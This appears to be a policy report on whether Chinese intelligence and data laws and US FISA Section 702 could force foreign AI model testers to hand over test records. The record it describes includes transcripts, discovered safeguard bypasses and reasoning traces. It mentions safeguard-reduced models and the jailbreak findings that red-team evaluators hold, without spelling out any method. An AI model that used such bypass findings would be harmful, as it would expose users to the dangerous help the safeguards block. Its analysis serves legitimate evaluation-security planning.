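# Intelligence and surveillance laws as grounds for refusing foreign testers access to AI models

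## What a foreign tester receives and how its government could obtain it

Developers of the most capable AI models often let outside testers, both private organisations and government offices, examine the models before release. These testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping users build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for ways around the safeguards meant to keep users from those capabilities. Developers mostly grant this access by choice, and they turn some testers away. One reason for refusing is that the tester's home government may have the legal power to make the tester hand over what it learned, which is called compelled disclosure.

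A developer considering refusal on this ground needs to know what the tester's government could take and how. That depends on what the tester holds as well as on which country it is in. Even under a sweeping law, a government can get very little from a tester that keeps almost nothing. If the tester has a copy of the model on its own servers, the exposure is serious even in a country with strict courts, because somebody could simply steal it.

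Four public bodies appear in most disputes over access. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models for the British government. Its civilian counterpart in the US Department of Commerce is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026 with 36 people.

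### What stays with the tester

Researchers usually sort access by depth. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the outputs. With grey-box access, the tester can also see some internal numbers, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or train the model further on the tester's own data. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and alter the model's internal workings. What a government could later obtain from the tester depends on the test record, meaning everything a test leaves with the tester: prompts, outputs, scores, discovered vulnerabilities, developer documents and login credentials. The access labels are a poor guide to this because they describe how closely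 a tester can examine a model.

| What the developer provides | What the tester can do | What the test record then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send prompts and read answers with the safeguards on | Prompts, answers, scores, any working way around the safeguards, a login |
| Safeguard-reduced model | Measure how much dangerous help the model can give | The dangerous answers themselves, such as attack code or laboratory advice |
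| Visible reasoning | Read the steps the model writes out before answering | Reasoning traces, which can show abilities that the final answer hides |
| Internal documents | Check the developer's own tests and safety claims | Reports, filter settings and descriptions of safeguards, or notes on them |
| Model weights | Run and alter the model on the tester's own machines | The model |

Most outside evaluations use black-box access, as Brundage and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues include in this category access to safeguard-reduced models, which have some refusals or filters removed so that testers can see what the models are able to do. Developers "frequently" give CAISI such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards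 and Technology (NIST). A tester with only black-box access may therefore hold answers that no member of the public could have obtained.

Experts disagree about which level of access includes a model's reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues count the raw traces as black-box access, while Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the London defence institute RUSI, place them one level deeper. Testers want the traces because they help show whether a model cannot do something or is declining to do it. Hurel and colleagues list them, with other outputs, among the material an adversary could exploit to get past a model's safeguards or train a partial copy of it.

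The documents testers receive vary even more. At the least, a developer confirms a single point, as when OpenAI told the testing organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That leaves very little for anyone to seize. At the most, Charnock and colleagues list full internal test reports, transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards, and the data a developer used to train refusals. UK AISI has acknowledged receiving material closer to this level, including non-public tooling and details of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI.

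Weights differ from other forms of access because whoever holds them can run the model without the developer monitoring its use or being able to revoke access. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, was then shared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Testers rarely need to hold the weights to study a model's internals. The developer can offer white-box tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, or it can invite the tester on site.

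Anyone with a working login can put new questions to the model, so a government that obtained a tester's login could learn more than the tester had already saved. Hurel and colleagues treat access that stays open after a test has ended as a risk in its own right.

To compare laws, suppose that a foreign tester has finished its work and holds 5,000 transcripts, 12 vulnerabilities that the developer has not yet patched, and one confidential document about the developer's safety measures. The tester does not have the model's weights, and the developer has closed the tester's login. Twelve vulnerabilities is a plausible number, since UK AISI has found dozens in pre-release tests, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

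A government that took this whole record would get 12 working methods for misusing the model, which it could use once the public release gave it an account, but it would not get the model itself. Those methods are probably the most urgent part of the loss, though each becomes useless when the developer fixes the flaw behind it. The safety document would stay useful for longer. Most of the transcripts would be of little interest, but if the tester had a model with reduced safeguards, a few might be dangerous to share with anyone.

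### Five routes to a government

A government can obtain the record most directly when the tester is part of that government. Nobody has to serve an order because the state already has the record, though how widely it is shared within the state still matters. NIST announced that staff from across the US government may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and the agreements with developers support testing in classified settings. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists the Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community among the bodies with which the centre coordinates evaluations. CAISI would be a foreign tester for a European developer, and the 12 vulnerabilities might reach a US intelligence agency in the ordinary course of the work.

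A private tester's record is not in the government's hands, so a government that wants it must serve an order under a law that binds the tester. Developers usually protect themselves with a non-disclosure agreement, which helps prevent gossip and carelessness but does not normally excuse the tester from obeying a valid legal order. The agreement can still require the tester to warn the developer, contest the order, or hand over no more than it must, as far as the law permits. In the example, a week's warning might be enough for the developer to patch some of the 12 flaws.

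The order may also go to a company that holds the tester's data. If a tester stores its transcripts with a cloud company, a government with authority over that company can demand them from it, and the tester may never hear of the demand. This government need not be the tester's own. For example, a Norwegian tester with an American host could face demands for its data from either country. If the tester encrypted the files and kept the keys to itself, the host can surrender only scrambled data, so the tester's storage arrangements are as relevant as its nationality. The same applies to the email service through which it reported the vulnerabilities.

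Interception and hacking require no cooperation from the tester or its host. An intelligence service can copy traffic as it crosses a network or break into the tester's machines. It can also steal a login, as criminals and states do in other industries. Hurel and colleagues cite an August 2025 attack in which intruders took access tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, then used the tokens to extract large volumes of customer data. A capable state can try to hack a tester anywhere, including in the developer's own city, which weakens this risk as a reason for refusing testers from one particular country. The tester's home government does have an advantage if it can tap domestic networks or compel local telephone and internet companies to help. Otherwise, the risk depends mainly on how well the tester secures its systems.

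A government could also obtain test results without compelling anyone, because public testers exist partly to tell the rest of government what they find. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for UK AISI, made voluntary information exchange one of the institute's three core functions and foresaw passing test results to other countries where that was safe and appropriate. In setting out its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI's name until February 2025) explained that it keeps proprietary and security-sensitive results out of its publications, but that policy does not by itself stop officials in other departments from seeing them.

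Informal sharing can also grow after a developer has signed an agreement. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories show that a tester's place in government can shift within months without any change in the law, though neither shows that anyone passed on a developer's secrets. Private testers also share information voluntarily. The one in the example might give its 12 vulnerabilities to the national cybersecurity agency because it believes the agency ought to know. A developer can forbid this in the access agreement, which is more effective against voluntary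 sharing than against a government order.

### Four questions to put to any law

Surveillance and intelligence statutes are long, and commentators often reduce them to the claim that a government "can get anything". The answers to four questions are more useful to someone deciding on access:

1. Whom does the law bind?
2. What can the government demand?
3. Who authorises the demand, and who reviews it?
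4. May the tester tell the developer?

Some laws apply to every citizen and organisation, others only to communications companies, and others only to public bodies. A narrower law may not cover the tester but still cover its cloud host. A law may also apply to a country's citizens when they work abroad, or to a company's data when it is stored in a foreign data centre. In those cases, moving the test to another country gives less protection than the developer hoped for.

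A government that can demand active help could obtain more than one that can demand only existing records. An order for stored data would give the government the 5,000 transcripts and the document. A duty to assist could require the tester's staff to explain how the 12 vulnerabilities work, keep a thirteenth secret, or use a live login to run fresh tests for an intelligence agency. Neither kind of order can obtain weights that the tester never had.

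A judge, a minister or the agency that wants the information might authorise the demand. Review might take place before the demand or long afterwards, and the tester may or may not have standing to object. These differences affect how likely a government is to use a power against a model tester, and for what purpose, but they do not reduce what it would obtain if the order went through. A developer worried about a single disastrous leak will therefore give them less weight than one worried about routine collection.

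Secrecy rules determine whether the developer can react to a government demand. If the tester may disclose the demand, the developer can patch the vulnerabilities, change the safeguards described in the document and perhaps postpone the release. If the law forbids disclosure, the tester cannot lawfully give the notice promised in its contract, and the developer cannot take the tester's silence as evidence that no demand was made.

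A law might bind only communications companies, cover stored files, require a judge's warrant and forbid the company to disclose that warrant. The tester in the example could truthfully say that such a law gives nobody power over it, but its host could still hand over all 5,000 transcripts without the tester or the developer knowing. Encrypting the transcripts with keys that only the tester holds would remove most of that risk. Encryption would help much less under a law that obliges the tester itself to assist, because the government could ask it for the keys.

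### Export controls are a separate ground

Sometimes the obstacle is the developer's own government. Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad or make available to foreigners, regardless of what the tester's home law permits. The US government created such an obstacle in June 2026 with a directive that led to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) then observed that Washington could cut off European access overnight. The US administration also asked developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but later withdrew the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the request nor its withdrawal followed a change in British surveillance law.

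The two grounds call for different remedies. If a developer fears compelled disclosure, it can shrink the test record, ask the tester to change its host or negotiate terms on notice, and it has to justify any refusal by its own judgement of the risk. If the developer's own government has barred the transfer, the developer needs that government's permission, and no promise from the tester can replace it. If a developer blames the tester's surveillance law when its own government's rules are the real obstacle, the tester ends up working on safeguards that would not get it access.

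## Chinese law: the National Intelligence Law and the duties around it

Governments and companies that exclude Chinese organisations for fear of compelled disclosure usually cite the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017), China's first public statute on intelligence work. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The legislature updated the law in April 2018 but kept this duty. Carlsson (2025) quotes Article 7 in the same terms in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre.

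### What the intelligence law requires

The law binds organisations and citizens in general, so it covers a model tester directly, whether the tester is a company, a university or a government institute. It does not define "organisation". *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, concludes that the word covers every company established in China, including foreign-owned ones.

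Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to require organisations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", as translated by the China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law. Translations of the verb vary from "demand" in Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) to the milder "request" in a paper on the Government of Canada's website. The difference matters little, because Article 7 already imposes the duty to help.

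Other articles also let officers question people, consult or take relevant files, and requisition communications equipment and premises. In the running example, they could copy the 5,000 transcripts, and the general duty to help would cover explaining the 12 vulnerabilities or handing over encryption keys.

The agencies do not need a judge's approval to use these powers. Officers need the appropriate credentials and must follow "relevant" state rules, which the law does not set out. Article 8 obliges the agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to leak trade secrets, and Article 27 gives anyone the right to complain about abuse. But as Tanner pointed out, the law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand. An agency could therefore copy the files months before a complaint succeeded.

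The tester could not safely warn the developer. Article 7 imposes a duty of secrecy, and the law also lets the authorities detain a person for up to 15 days for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work, or prosecute if the leak is a crime. The same penalties apply to obstructing intelligence officers, and the agency can also recommend that the person's employer dismiss or discipline them. A promise in the access agreement to notify the developer therefore gives the developer little protection, even if the tester signs it in good faith.

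### Two laws on handing over data

An officer who wanted only files could use a more specific statute. Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) obliges organisations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security organs need data to protect national security or investigate crime. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a Stanford University translation, defines "data" as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so the duty covers the whole test record. The officer must first complete "strict" approval formalities, though the article names no approving body. An organisation that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $70,000), and the managers responsible may be fined up to 100,000 yuan each.

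Article 36, by contrast, bars anyone from giving data stored on the Chinese mainland to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. The tester can still send its results to the developer, which is neither. But if the developer suspected the tester of misusing the record and persuaded an American court to order the tester to produce its files, the tester would need Beijing's permission to comply. The fine for complying without permission can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases, ten times the maximum for refusing a Chinese security organ.

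The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a revision in force since July 2023, gives counterespionage officers separate powers to inspect an organisation's electronic equipment and acquire its documents and data. The head of a state security organ at city level or above gives approval, so the service seeking the material authorises its own requests. Officers must keep their demands within the scope of the counterespionage task and may use what they obtain only for counterespionage work. However, Article 70 extends the law's provisions to other acts that endanger national security, which considerably loosens the restriction to counterespionage.

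Under Article 68, a tester can ask for administrative reconsideration of a penalty within 60 days and then sue. A company could in principle refuse, accept the fine and argue its case in court. The fines are small enough for a large company to absorb, but its managers might not risk the attention of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

The revised law could also make the test less useful. Its definition of espionage includes illegally providing data "related to national security or interests" in collusion with a foreign organisation, and Carlsson notes that Chinese law does not define those national interests. A Chinese tester might hesitate to tell an American developer that its model can break into software common in Chinese ministries. The developer could then receive a report that omits the more alarming findings, which would stay in China.

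### The 48-hour rule for software vulnerabilities

In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries issued rules on software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that attackers can exploit. The rules require companies to report these flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the deadline as current.

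*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team. That team's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, a contractor for the Chinese military and a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In an interview with The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Cary compared this to Washington ordering companies to report flaws to CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency, and then having the CIA and the National Security Agency join CISA in working on the database.

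Commentators disagree about whom the 48-hour duty binds. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, applies it to both companies and researchers. Accounts closer to the text are narrower. The law firm Garrigues and the article-by-article summary in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* both list reporting among the obligations of suppliers of network products. Chambers applies the duty to network operators too. A different provision only encourages outside researchers to tell the supplier, according to a summary by HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes.

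Under the narrower reading, which seems the better one, the rules do not bind a tester that only examines someone else's model, but regulators may apply them more strictly in practice. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that researchers must also report flaws they find in other companies' code. They cite Alibaba Cloud, which Chinese regulators penalised in 2021 for not reporting a flaw in Log4j, widely used open-source software that Alibaba did not own. A tester that runs its own network might also count as a network operator if it uses the flawed product. A developer that does business in China may have to report the flaw itself.

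It is also unclear what counts as a vulnerability. The 12 in the example are ways around a model's safeguards. Officials drafted the rules in 2021 with ordinary software and hardware in mind, so a prompt that gets a chatbot past its refusals may fall outside them. But in a test of hacking ability, the model may discover real flaws in other companies' products, and the rules plainly cover flaws of that kind.

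A Chinese tester might not be allowed to report such discoveries to the developer. According to The Record's summary, the rules ban giving vulnerability details to any overseas organisation other than the product's own supplier. If an American model found a flaw in a German company's database software, the tester could tell the German company but apparently not the American developer. If the rules apply to the 12 safeguard flaws at all, the tester could report those to the developer but not to another foreign tester such as UK AISI.

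### How much the wording matters

A month after the intelligence law was adopted, Tanner, a specialist in Chinese law enforcement, argued that it moved citizens' legal obligations from "defense" to "offense". The earlier Counterespionage Law required people to help guard against foreign spies, whereas the new law obliged them to help China's own agencies gather intelligence. He noted that it defines neither "intelligence" nor "intelligence work", and that Article 2 connects such work with major national decisions and economic and social development. On this broad reading, a report on what a leading American model can do would easily count as intelligence.

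Jeremy Daum, who edits the website China Law Translate, disputed this in 2024. He doubts that Article 7 was meant to make people actively help gather information. The law punishes obstruction but has no penalty for failing to help, and the phrase "in accordance with law" may bring in limits from other statutes, such as the one protecting personal information. Daum thinks the best guide to what "intelligence" means is Article 11, which concerns conduct that endangers China's security or interests and has some foreign involvement.

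His point about penalties is correct for the intelligence law itself, although Tanner observed that the law never distinguishes obstruction from simply failing to assist. The point hardly matters for a tester's files, because the Data Security Law fines anyone who refuses to hand them over. It matters more for active help, because a Chinese evaluator that declined to run new tests for an intelligence agency would have a better argument that it had broken no rule carrying a penalty.

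The other limits protect a test record less well. The record contains little personal information, and the ban on leaking trade secrets restricts what officers do with a document after collecting it. Even Daum's narrow definition of intelligence might cover the record. If an American model can find flaws in software that Chinese banks use, an official could describe the model's development as foreign conduct that endangers China's security.

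Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, and others think this debate over wording misses the main issue, which is that China lacks courts able to refuse the state. Carlsson similarly argues that basic power relations and custom make it hard for individuals and companies to resist the authorities, and that the law confirmed existing practice. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage*, an analysis from August 2017, also called the law partly a catch-up move. Daum largely agrees about the practical position, accepting that a direct request from security officials would be hard to resist.

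This is the most persuasive of the arguments, and it makes Article 7 less important as evidence. If the state's power does not come from the statute, a developer would have had much the same reason for caution in 2016, and a lawyer's opinion that the article does not apply is little reassurance now. Court review of penalties under the Counterespionage Law weakens the argument only slightly. Tanner pointed to 2016 regulations that punish lawyers for statements or actions deemed to threaten national security, which may limit how hard a Chinese lawyer would fight such a case. The argument cannot show how often officials would bother to ask a model tester for anything.

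### Subsidiaries and citizens abroad

On Mannheimer Swartling's reading, a Chinese evaluator could still be subject to the intelligence law if it ran the test from an office in Singapore or London. The law has no territorial limit, unlike China's Cybersecurity Law, which applies to networks within the country. The legislature kept that limit when it amended the Cybersecurity Law, as a translation by CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, shows. The firm concluded that the intelligence law could cover the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent company and Chinese citizens living anywhere, but would not cover the foreign parent of a Chinese subsidiary.

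The firm says that it read an English version literally, in the light of public international law, and did not interpret the statute as a Chinese court would. Its inference from a change in the drafting is also open to dispute. A draft of May 2017 listed the bodies with a duty to help, including "enterprises", and the final text replaced the list with "organisations". Mannheimer Swartling and Carlsson take this for a deliberate catch-all, while Tanner thought that the drafters had been forced to soften the law. The catch-all reading fits the final wording better, because a company is ordinarily an organisation. Tanner himself doubted that the change would help foreign businesses much.

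Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, submitted the opposite view in May 2018. Its Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, advised that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China did not fall under the law's territorial jurisdiction. Even if that is right, the parent company can instruct a subsidiary, replace its directors or ask for a copy of its files. The London office of an evaluator headquartered in Beijing therefore adds little protection unless the parent has no access to the test record.

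Citizenship is a much weaker ground for refusal. Mannheimer Swartling's literal reading of the law would cover a Chinese researcher employed by a British university, and the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese law may compel cooperation from Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China. But Chinese officials cannot enforce a fine or a detention order in Britain, and a researcher who obeyed them could break British law. Pressure would more likely come through relatives or property in China, which does not depend on citizenship. Carlsson cites Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who China claims has resumed his Chinese citizenship. A developer that excluded every tester with a Chinese employee would lose many good testers and still admit others open to the same pressure.

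### The Huawei precedent

The law became a standard ground for exclusion during the argument over Huawei's role in 5G mobile networks. In August 2018 Australia shut out 5G suppliers likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions" from a foreign government. In June 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission designated Huawei a national security threat, relying on the company's duty under Chinese law to assist the intelligence services.

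Neither government published an order showing that Chinese intelligence had used Article 7 to compel Huawei. The University of Hong Kong's *National Intelligence Law (China)* reproduces news reports from February 2019 in which officials disagreed over whether such proof was necessary. A British cybersecurity official had seen no hard evidence that Huawei gathered intelligence and saw no need for a ban. Andrus Ansip, then a vice-president of the European Commission, replied in effect that by the time anyone had proof it would be too late. Britain did order Huawei out of its 5G networks in July 2020, but the immediate reason was new US sanctions that disrupted the company's chip supply.

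Ansip's argument suits telephone networks, where the supplier has access for many years and replacing its equipment is slow and expensive. The case for excluding a model tester before there is any sign of misuse is weaker, because a test may last a few weeks and the developer can revoke the tester's login in minutes. The case remains strong for anything the tester keeps, since a developer cannot recall a document once a government has read it.

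The evidence about vulnerability reports is stronger than any that emerged about Huawei. Cary and Del Rosso cite research from 2017 indicating that the Ministry of State Security withheld critical flaws from publication in a database it runs so that Chinese hackers could use them. They also cite Microsoft, which in 2022 thought the 48-hour rule was a likely reason Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws. This shows Chinese intelligence using technical findings that others had reported for defensive purposes, though none of it concerns AI testing.

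The Huawei reasoning has since spread beyond telecommunications. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) describes how other countries began to scrutinise Chinese companies and citizens in general. In AI, Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese ownership and refused access to a Chinese think tank.

### A state laboratory, a university and a private evaluator

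If the tester in the example is a Chinese ministry's laboratory, the state already has the record. Article 5 of the intelligence law requires other state bodies to work closely with the intelligence agencies, so a request from an agency to the laboratory would be routine. The Data Security Law obliges state bodies to protect trade secrets, but it forbids only leaking them or passing them on illegally. A developer should assume that the agencies can read everything it gives such a laboratory, and should share only what it would be willing to give them directly.

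A Chinese university is an "organisation" under the intelligence law and must cooperate with data demands, just as a company must. In practice, how exposed the record is depends a good deal on the department. Shanghai Jiao Tong University runs a vulnerability database that feeds into the national one, and researchers and students contribute to it voluntarily. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the university has also supported hacking campaigns by the Chinese military. If the testers worked in a department with such ties, the 12 vulnerabilities might reach an intelligence agency through professional habit, without any order. A group that studies bias in language models would be less likely to pass them on, although officials could still demand them.

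A developer should ask whether a private evaluator has other business with the state. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 cybersecurity companies that supply the Ministry of State Security with at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year. An evaluator on that list would have a standing reason to hand over what it found, and a developer could reasonably refuse it on that ground alone. An evaluator with no such ties might be willing to keep the record private until officials asked for it. It would then have to break its contract with the developer or face a fine, possibly with detention if officials treated its refusal as obstruction.

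Ownership matters more than the evaluator's good intentions. If the evaluator is the Shanghai office of a French company, the office must cooperate, but the parent in Paris probably falls outside the intelligence law. The French company could keep the transcripts and the safety document in France and give its Shanghai staff no means of retrieving them. An evaluator with a Chinese parent cannot offer that separation, so the developer would have to keep the record on its own servers and fix each flaw as the testers found it. Officials could still question the staff about what they remembered, which might well include how most of the 12 vulnerabilities worked.

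## US law: Section 702 and the tester as a service provider

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the closest American counterpart to China's duty to assist. It let intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad through American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. It is narrower than China's Article 7, which binds every organisation, because it binds only "electronic communication service providers", a category Congress widened in April 2024. Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but developers still have to take it into account because collection under it can continue until March 2027 and the government wants it restored.

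The law matters mainly for private testers, since the US government needs no order to see what CAISI holds.

### From certification to directive

Under the original 1978 Act, agencies that want to monitor someone's communications inside the United States generally apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order naming that target. They must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. For foreigners abroad, Section 702, added in 2008, replaced these individual applications with a yearly one.

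According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence first write a certification that sets rules for choosing targets, handling information about Americans and searching what the agencies collect. The court can demand corrections or approve the certification for up to a year. It reviews the rules but does not approve each target.

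The government can then send service providers directives that oblige them to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, and to keep it secret. The agencies identify targets by email address or telephone number. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to official figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the privacy news site anoni.net.

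A provider can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, but it cannot tell the customer, so the customer does not know to object. The court's rulings are also slow to be published. The judge who reviewed the programme in March 2026 found serious problems with the tools that agencies use to filter their searches. The law required the government to publish that opinion by 13 September, but Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that it had not done so eleven days later.

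### Why foreign developers are more exposed

Section 702 protects "US persons" from being targeted. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and companies incorporated in the United States. A French or Chinese developer's staff in their home country have no such protection.

If the tester in the running example is a private company in California and the developer is in Paris, the agencies cannot target the tester, but they can target an engineer in Paris. If the engineer uses an American email service, the agencies could obtain from it the safety document sent to California and the report on the 12 vulnerabilities sent back. The 5,000 transcripts would be harder to obtain if they stayed on the tester's own machines, because they would not be messages to or from a target. In 2024 Congress also barred the agencies from collecting messages that merely mention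 a target, so they could not collect an internal email in California on the basis that it discussed the French company.

The agencies must also be seeking foreign intelligence of a kind that the certification covers. Certifications disclosed in earlier years covered foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, and weapons proliferation. A Chinese state laboratory clearly falls into the first category. A private French company probably does not, though a test of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon might fall under proliferation. The government has not published the March 2026 certification, so a developer cannot check its scope.

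An American developer using the same Californian tester faces much less risk. The agencies cannot target either company, and the statute forbids them to target a foreigner as a pretext for monitoring a particular American. But the developer's messages are exposed when it writes to foreigners. If it emailed details of a flaw to an official at UK AISI whom the agencies had targeted, they would collect the email along with the official's other correspondence. The FBI could then search for the developer's name without a warrant. It made 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

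Because of the nationality rule, replacing an American tester with a non-American one can also expose more data to surveillance. If the Paris developer chose an evaluator in Lyon that kept its files with an American cloud company, the agencies could target the evaluator as well as the developer. They could then collect the 5,000 transcripts in the evaluator's cloud account, which they could not do when the evaluator was Californian. Refusing the American tester would also not protect the developer's own email accounts with American providers.

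A developer worried about Section 702 should therefore look first at how it exchanges files with the tester. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the provider could hand over little more than account details and a record of who contacted whom. The surveillance court has not publicly said how far the duty of "assistance" could oblige a provider to weaken its encryption.

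### The definition of a service provider

Before April 2024, the definition covered telecommunications carriers, services through which users send or receive messages, and companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. It also included any other "communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or in storage, and the officers, employees and agents of all these businesses.

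One company refused a directive, arguing that it did not fit any of these categories. The surveillance court agreed in 2022, and so did its court of review in 2023. The published opinions conceal what the company does, but *The New York Times* later reported that the dispute concerned a data centre.

Congress responded with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. The Act expanded the definition of a provider to include any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Access to the equipment is enough, even if the business does not provide a communications service or have access to the messages themselves. The Act also added "custodian" to the list of people who can receive a directive on a provider's behalf.

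Congress exempted entities that serve primarily as one of the following:

- public accommodation, such as hotels
- dwellings
- community facilities, such as hospitals
- food service establishments

The list of exemptions does not include offices, warehouses or laboratories. Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who had advised the surveillance court as an outside expert, warned that the new wording would still cover commercial landlords and shared workspaces. The Justice Department responded to such criticism in a letter to senators, promising to use the new category only for the type of provider involved in the court case.

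A cloud host is the easiest business to classify because it offers storage and processing to the public. It was a service provider before 2024 and remains one. It must hand over the communications of a targeted foreigner, but the government cannot use Section 702 to target the Californian evaluator's account. The host may still have to hand over the evaluator's messages to the Paris engineer if the engineer's account is with the same company.

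The evaluator's own position is less clear. Under the old definition, it had a good argument that it sold research and was not a communications business. The argument was weaker if the evaluator ran its own email server, because some American courts have treated employers that give their staff email as providers of a communication service. The argument was weaker still if the evaluator ran an online platform where the public could store and test models.

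Read literally, the 2024 wording probably covers the evaluator. It provides a service to developers, it has access to servers and laptops that store messages, and none of the exemptions fits. The government could then order it to supply its correspondence with the Paris engineer from its own machines, so keeping that correspondence away from large email companies would not protect it. End-to-end encryption would not protect it either, because the evaluator holds one set of keys.

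If the French developer runs the model on its own servers, every prompt and answer is an electronic transmission between California and a French company. The government could also argue that these are communications with a foreign target, so Section 702 would cover the 5,000 transcripts. The evaluator could reply that using a software tool is different from corresponding with its maker. The statute's broad definition of electronic communication favours the government, though the agencies would first have to designate the French company or its staff as a target.

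The old definition almost certainly did not cover the landlord of the evaluator's office unless the landlord supplied internet service. The new one plausibly covers a landlord that can enter the room where the network equipment stands, and its exceptions for dwellings and hotels do not apply to an office building. The landlord could not hand over transcripts, but it might have to let an agency attach a device to the network. If the evaluator encrypts its traffic, the device would collect little beyond the addresses of the computers the evaluator contacts.

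All this depends on how the government reads the statute, and the Justice Department has promised to apply it much more narrowly. If it keeps that promise, the evaluator and the landlord are outside the new category unless they do something similar to what the company in the court case did. But the promise is a policy that a later Attorney General could drop, and any change might stay secret for months. A developer can reasonably treat a directive to an evaluator as unlikely, but it should not accept a lawyer's assurance that the statute rules one out.

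### The 2026 lapse

The 2024 Act extended Section 702 by only two years. Congress passed two short extensions in the spring of 2026, and the second, *S. 4465* (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 April to 12 June. Another extension failed in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House then failed to pass a short-term extension on 11 June, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democratic opposition had hardened after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies.

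The lapse automatically repealed all of FISA's Title VII, which contains Section 702 and the definition of a service provider. Under the transition rules, however, existing orders, authorisations and directives remain in force until they expire. Lawmakers and congressional aides say the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, calculates that the certification runs until 17 March 2027.

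Some commentators expected providers to resist directives after the repeal because they doubted their duty to comply or feared lawsuits from customers. The Congressional Research Service gives good reasons to think this would fail. The transition rules preserve the providers' protection from liability, and the court can still order a provider to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. In 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired, the same court decided that it could still enforce directives issued under that law.

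A tester that had never received a directive before June is in a less certain position. The transition rules preserve the yearly authorisation as well as the directives, so the government could argue that it may still serve new directives under that authorisation. The tester could answer that Congress meant only to let existing arrangements run out. The 2008 decision does not settle the point, because it concerned a directive the government issued before the law expired.

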